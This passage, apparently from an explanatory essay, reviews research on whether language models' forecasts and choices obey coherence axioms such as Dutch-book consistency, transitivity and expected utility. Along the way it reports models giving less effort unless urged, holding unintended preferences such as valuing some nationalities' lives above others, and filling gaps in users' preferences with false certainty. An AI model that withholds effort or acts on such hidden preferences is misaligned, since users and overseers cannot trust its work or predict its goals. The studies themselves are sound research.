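Relevant information could also make the forecasts less coherent, as it did when the researchers named the company or added a news headline about it. The forecasts became more coherent when the prompt listed how often past returns had fallen in each range, but much less coherent when the researchers told the model to count the returns in each range itself and start from the result.

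Forecasts were also less coherent when the events had more logical connections. In one test, Andrews and Sarkar used sets of eight questions about two stocks. In some sets, four of the events together made up a fifth. For example, a large fall in one stock was split into four cases according to what the other stock did. The other sets had no such connection. The guaranteed profit was about 0.001 higher for the connected sets.

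### Would more coherent forecasts be more accurate?

An earlier study suggests that making a model's forecasts more coherent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether forecasts from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed ten logical rules, for example that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. They too found that more consistent forecasters were more accurate. They then built a system that generated related questions and adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the inconsistencies. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the system used, but not on other rules, and they became no more accurate.

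The accuracy theorem allows for this because it guarantees only a better total score across a set of related forecasts, and the forecast someone cares about may still get worse. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to both A and not-A, and A is true. Moving both to 0.5 lowers the total Brier penalty from 0.52 to 0.50, but raises the penalty on A from 0.16 to 0.25.

Training for accuracy seems more promising. According to *Revealed Rationality*, Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the outcomes of past forecasting questions, and it then violated fewer of Paleka's rules, though nobody had trained it to follow them. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Qiu and colleagues, which found that language models apply Bayes' rule badly to new information but improve a lot after training on a Bayesian model's predictions.

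How incoherent a model appears also depends on the measure. Suppose one model gives an event and its negation probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, and another gives them 0.89 and 0.01. Both sums differ from 1 by 0.10, so Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.05 in both cases. Paleka and colleagues' measure is based on trading in a hypothetical market that uses the logarithmic score, which penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. It is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

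All these profits are hypothetical. The researchers calculated what a bookmaker could win if the models bet at their stated probabilities, but never offered the models a bet. The results are therefore evidence about probabilism, but not about the further assumption that an agent's credences fix its betting prices.

### Do models rank options consistently?

Other experiments test whether a model's choices are transitive. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on a set of gambles that psychologists use to look for cycles in people's choices. One gamble offers a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00, the next an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75, and so on down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Someone who picks the larger prize when the odds are close, but the better odds when they are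 far apart, will prefer each gamble to the next and yet prefer the last to the first.

Over 60,000 choices, the models rarely preferred gamble A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers ran 600 statistical tests and found substantial evidence of such intransitivity in only 11, all involving versions fine-tuned for chat. However, they combined the answers from both orders of presentation. A model that always took whichever gamble came first would choose each one half the time, so this method would not reveal a cycle.

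Buchanan and Foster tested the effect of order directly in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026). They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The table shows the scores of five models, where 1 is perfect.

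| Model | No cycles among three portfolios | Equal treatment of identical portfolios | Same odds after adding a worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |

Apart from Claude 4.5 Haiku, all 12 models scored at least 0.957 on transitivity. But when the two portfolios were identical, most models almost always gave the same letter instead of choosing each letter half the time. Buchanan and Foster point out that this does the user no harm, since the user gets the same portfolio either way.

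A model that takes the first option whenever two portfolios are nearly identical could lose money. A trader can list a slightly worse portfolio first, persuade the model to swap, and then repeat this with one that is slightly worse still. Buchanan and Foster found that every model favored a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk, but their test averaged the results over both orders of the options, so it doesn't rule out this kind of exploitation.

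The last column of the table measures the effect of adding a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than both of the others. Adding it shouldn't affect the choice between those two. This property is called "independence of irrelevant alternatives" and is different from the Independence axiom, which is about mixing gambles. If the third portfolio doubles the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, for example from 3:1 to 6:1, the score for that comparison is 0.67. The extra option usually changed how strongly a model favored one portfolio rather than which one it favored.

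"Completeness" also has an unusual meaning here, which is that the model answers with one of the letters on the menu instead of some other text. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.758 on this measure, while most models scored close to 1. A model with a preferential gap between two portfolios would still get a perfect score as long as it picked one of them.

All 12 models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. By Buchanan and Foster's estimates, Qwen 3 8B would prefer a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% to one with 5% and 20%, while Ministral 3 8B would prefer the safer one. Both models are almost perfectly transitive, so coherence did not determine their goals. A developer could set the goal through fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward two attitudes to risk that they had chosen in advance, its choices closely matched both.

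### One ranking or several?

A model can pass these tests even if no single ranking explains its choices. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. Its most frequent choices are transitive. But if it had one ranking and its answers varied only because of random noise, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time, since A is further ahead of C than of B.

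Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied this stricter test to seven open-weight models. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and with four wordings. For nearly every model and task, a single ranking plus noise couldn't explain the answers. The violations persisted when the researchers looked only at answers to the same wording in the same order.

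Some of the choices were circular. In the car dilemma, gpt-oss-20b sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model has several consistent rankings and draws one at random for each answer. The combined results can then be circular, as majority votes can be. In the car dilemma, they estimated that DeepSeek-R1 14B had the equivalent of almost five rankings and Gemma 4 31B had only one. For jokes, they estimated about three for Gemma. Estimates close to five are less reliable, because their method was less accurate at that number in tests on artificial data.

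They interpret the rankings as different perspectives that a model learned from the many people who wrote its training text or rated its answers. That is plausible for moral dilemmas, but the method also found almost five rankings in OLMo 3 7B when the task was to compare city populations. Cities have only one correct ranking by population, so these rankings must reflect something other than values, such as gaps in the model's knowledge.

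This picture matches the conjecture that an agent with incomplete preferences behaves as if it chose a utility function at random before each game. But it doesn't show that these models have preferential gaps. That would require checking whether a model still chooses either of two options when one is slightly improved.

Models may also fill gaps in other people's preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which a list of someone's preferences left two bundles of goods unranked. Two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they correctly answered every matched question that had a definite answer. An assistant that fills such gaps for a user will seem more certain than the user about what the user wants.

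### Testing the four axioms

*Sparks of Rationality* tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that models that reason before answering comply with them more often than models that don't. This held across model families and sizes. However, the sample questions are often easier to pass than the axioms are to satisfy.

To test completeness, the researchers asked models to choose between options such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, and then asked again with the options in the opposite order. A model passed if it made the same choice both times. An agent with a preferential gap would also pass if it habitually picked the earlier payment. In another sample exchange, Qwen3-4B had to choose between $20 and $30. It reasoned that it couldn't receive money and should therefore answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

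To test continuity, the researchers had the models choose between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. They raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched from the certain $20 to the gamble and didn't switch back. But an agent that refuses any risk of getting $10, however small, violates the continuity axiom and still passes, because it switches when the chance of $30 reaches 100%.

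Buchanan and Foster's continuity test has the same limitation. They gradually changed a portfolio so that it moved from below a fixed alternative in the model's ranking to above it, and checked whether the model's choice switched along the way. All the models scored 1, but an investor who puts low risk strictly before high returns would too, because she would switch as soon as the portfolio became the safer of the two.

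A better test could include smaller risks, but no finite list of questions is enough to test continuity. *Revealed Rationality* notes that continuity conditions have no content when the number of options is finite. A model that turns down a one-in-a-million risk might still accept one in a trillion. An experiment can show at most whether the model accepts the risks it is likely to face.

The sample question for Independence in *Sparks of Rationality* offers a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The gamble with the $30 prize pays at least as much whatever happens, so an agent with Allais's preferences would choose it too. The instructions for this test and the continuity test were also to maximize money, so a model could pass by comparing average payoffs without having any preferences of its own.

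Even an Allais test would be hard to interpret. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that Allais's pattern of choices doesn't show which assumption has failed. The pattern is usually read as violating Independence, but the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that the agent may satisfy Independence but lack a complete ranking of the options.

Other experiments in *Sparks of Rationality* provide better, though indirect, evidence. Without being told to maximize money, Qwen3-4B switched from a guaranteed payment to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff became larger. The researchers estimated that the weight it gave each probability was close to the probability itself. An agent that weighs probabilities this way wouldn't make Allais's choices. But when the researchers prompted the model to act as if it felt fear, it almost never gambled.

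Most of the models also strongly preferred a bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls to a bet on an urn with an unknown mixture. People who do this often violate separability across states, but we can't tell from the sample question whether the models do, because only a red ball wins. An expected-utility maximizer who suspected that the unknown urn contained mostly black balls would make the same choice. To rule this out, the researchers would also have to offer a prize for black. Someone who still preferred the known urn would then be treating both colors as less likely than one half in the unknown urn.

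### Prices that don't match

The clearest example in *Sparks of Rationality* of prices a trader could exploit comes from a test in which models priced small items such as a mug or a notebook. On average, Qwen3-4B would pay up to $7.89 for an item it didn't own but would sell one it owned for as little as $5.17. If the model acted on those prices, a trader could sell it an item, buy the item back and keep $2.72. All the tested models had this kind of gap between their buying and selling prices.

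People usually have the opposite gap, which psychologists call the endowment effect. They ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. The gap protects them from being pumped in this way, since nobody can profit by selling to them at the lower price and buying back at the higher one, though economists often treat it as irrational. The researchers suspected that the models interpreted selling as getting rid of something unwanted. The models' selling price was higher when the researchers described the item as a gift that someone else wanted to buy than when they said the owner wanted to get rid of it, but it stayed below the buying price.

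In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) looked for a different kind of mismatch. They described a person's tastes to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and asked what that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In separate sessions, they asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another.

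A model's answers to related questions should agree. Suppose a model predicts that someone would pay at most $400 for a morning flight and $350 for an evening flight, and both cost $300. The person should then stop preferring the morning flight once its price rises by $50. If the model instead predicts that this takes a rise of $80, no pair of values for the two flights fits all its answers.

The researchers looked for the values that best fitted each model's answers, averaging them over 15 repetitions to cancel out most random variation. Some mismatch remained for every model. It was fairly small for flights and apartments, at 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price, but was 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. In 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two ways of asking clearly favored opposite offers.

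Ford and colleagues assume that each dollar matters equally to the person, so that values and prices are on the same scale. Someone on a tight budget, like the man who needs his bus fare, could violate this assumption without being incoherent. The experiment also concerns a model's judgments about somebody else, not its own preferences. But many proposed assistants use such judgments to estimate a user's utility function and then act on it. Their estimates depend partly on how the designer phrased the questions.

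### Do fitted utilities guide action?

Other researchers have fitted utilities to the models' own choices. According to *Revealed Rationality*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models mostly satisfy the expected-utility axioms, but sometimes have unappealing goals. Such studies have uncovered preferences that developers didn't intend, such as valuing the lives of people from some countries above others. If these preferences also guide a model's actions, they are a safety problem.

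In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models' preferences become incentives. They first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people of one nationality or another, or adopting one of two policies. They fitted a utility to each outcome and used these utilities to predict choices left out of the fit. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time.

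This is compatible with the finding that models seem to have several rankings, because a single ranking can predict most choices correctly, especially between outcomes that are far apart, and still fail to explain the pattern in the remaining choices.

The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other models judged which text was better without knowing what was at stake. As a check, the researchers also compared prompts that differed in other ways:

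| Difference between the two prompts | Prompt whose win rate is shown | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high or low | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without urging to do well | With urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | Harmful cause | 40.5% |

The 51.2% for preferred outcomes is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. The other comparisons show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges detected the difference.

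The models wrote noticeably better when the prompt told them to try hard, even though a win would fund care at a children's hospital either way, so they weren't doing their best without that instruction. This matters because a defender of fitted utilities could object that a maximizer wouldn't behave differently for different outcomes either. If effort has no downside and both outcomes are worth having, it should do its best in either case. Zhou and Ackerman also report that offering highly ranked outcomes didn't produce better work than offering nothing.

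Alternatively, the models may not have believed in the sponsor. That would explain why good outcomes had no effect, but it fits less well with the finding that harmful causes made the work worse. The models may have learned in training to avoid helping with anything that looks harmful, whatever outcome they expect.

The fitted utilities may still predict some behavior outside the original choices. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Bales's premise of Informativeness, that knowing an AI maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do, therefore seems to hold for only some kinds of behavior. We can't assume that a utility function fitted to a model's answers to hypothetical questions describes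 what the model is trying to achieve when it performs tasks.

### Inconsistent errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether future AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same task many times and split the average error into bias (how far the typical answer is from the right one) and variance (how much the answers differ from one another).

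Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so it scores 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9, so it scores 1. A model that alternates between 10 and 16 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 9, so it scores 0.5.

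Low variance is a different property from the coherence in coherence arguments. The pizza customer makes the same circular trades every time, so her behavior is incoherent but has no variance. An agent that is indifferent between two options can choose randomly without violating any axiom. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, gpt-oss-120b nearly always repeated its answers, but those answers still allowed a Dutch book.

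Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half of these answers than in the shorter half, though both halves were about equally accurate.

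The share of error due to variance did not consistently rise with model size. In the Qwen3 family, it fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. A model's answers can also vary less even as this share rises. For example, if squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 4, variance's share of the error rises from 50% to 80%.

Allowing the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share of error due to variance for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This is compatible with the result about longer reasoning, because a model that happens to reason for a long time may be struggling, while one with a larger budget has more opportunity to correct its mistakes. Averaging several answers reduced the share more. If a model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 9, averaging nine independent answers reduces the variance to 1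 and the share from 50% to 10%. As Hägele and colleagues point out, an agent that acts in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence supports this for tasks with a known right answer, where a developer can train against consistent mistakes. The evidence is weaker for goals that training rewards by accident, since a model could learn those reliably. Hägele and colleagues likewise warn that bias, or consistent error, could dominate when developers specify the wrong objective.

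### Offers in sequence

None of these experiments presents a model with a series of linked offers in one conversation, although much of the dispute about money pumps depends on how an agent responds to such a series. *Revealed Rationality* mentions that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) constructed Dutch books and money pumps that exploit models' incoherent answers. But separate questions can't show whether a model would take account of offers it has already turned down, and doing so could protect it from the money pumps for Completeness and Independence.

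The egg and album example suggests a test. An experimenter could first ask a model many times to choose between the album and the egg alone. She could then offer it the egg with a dollar and, only if it turned that down, let it choose between the album and the egg alone. If the model sometimes picks the egg alone in the first case but never in the second, it is following Thornley's policy and the pump fails. If it picks the egg alone equally often in both, it is ignoring the offer it turned down and will sometimes lose the dollar for nothing.

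A similar test would work for the package principle. If a model prices bets on A and not-A at 0.60 each in separate conversations, the experimenter could sell it one bet for 0.60 and then ask, in the same conversation, what it would pay for the other. Any answer above 0.40 would expose it to a sure loss.
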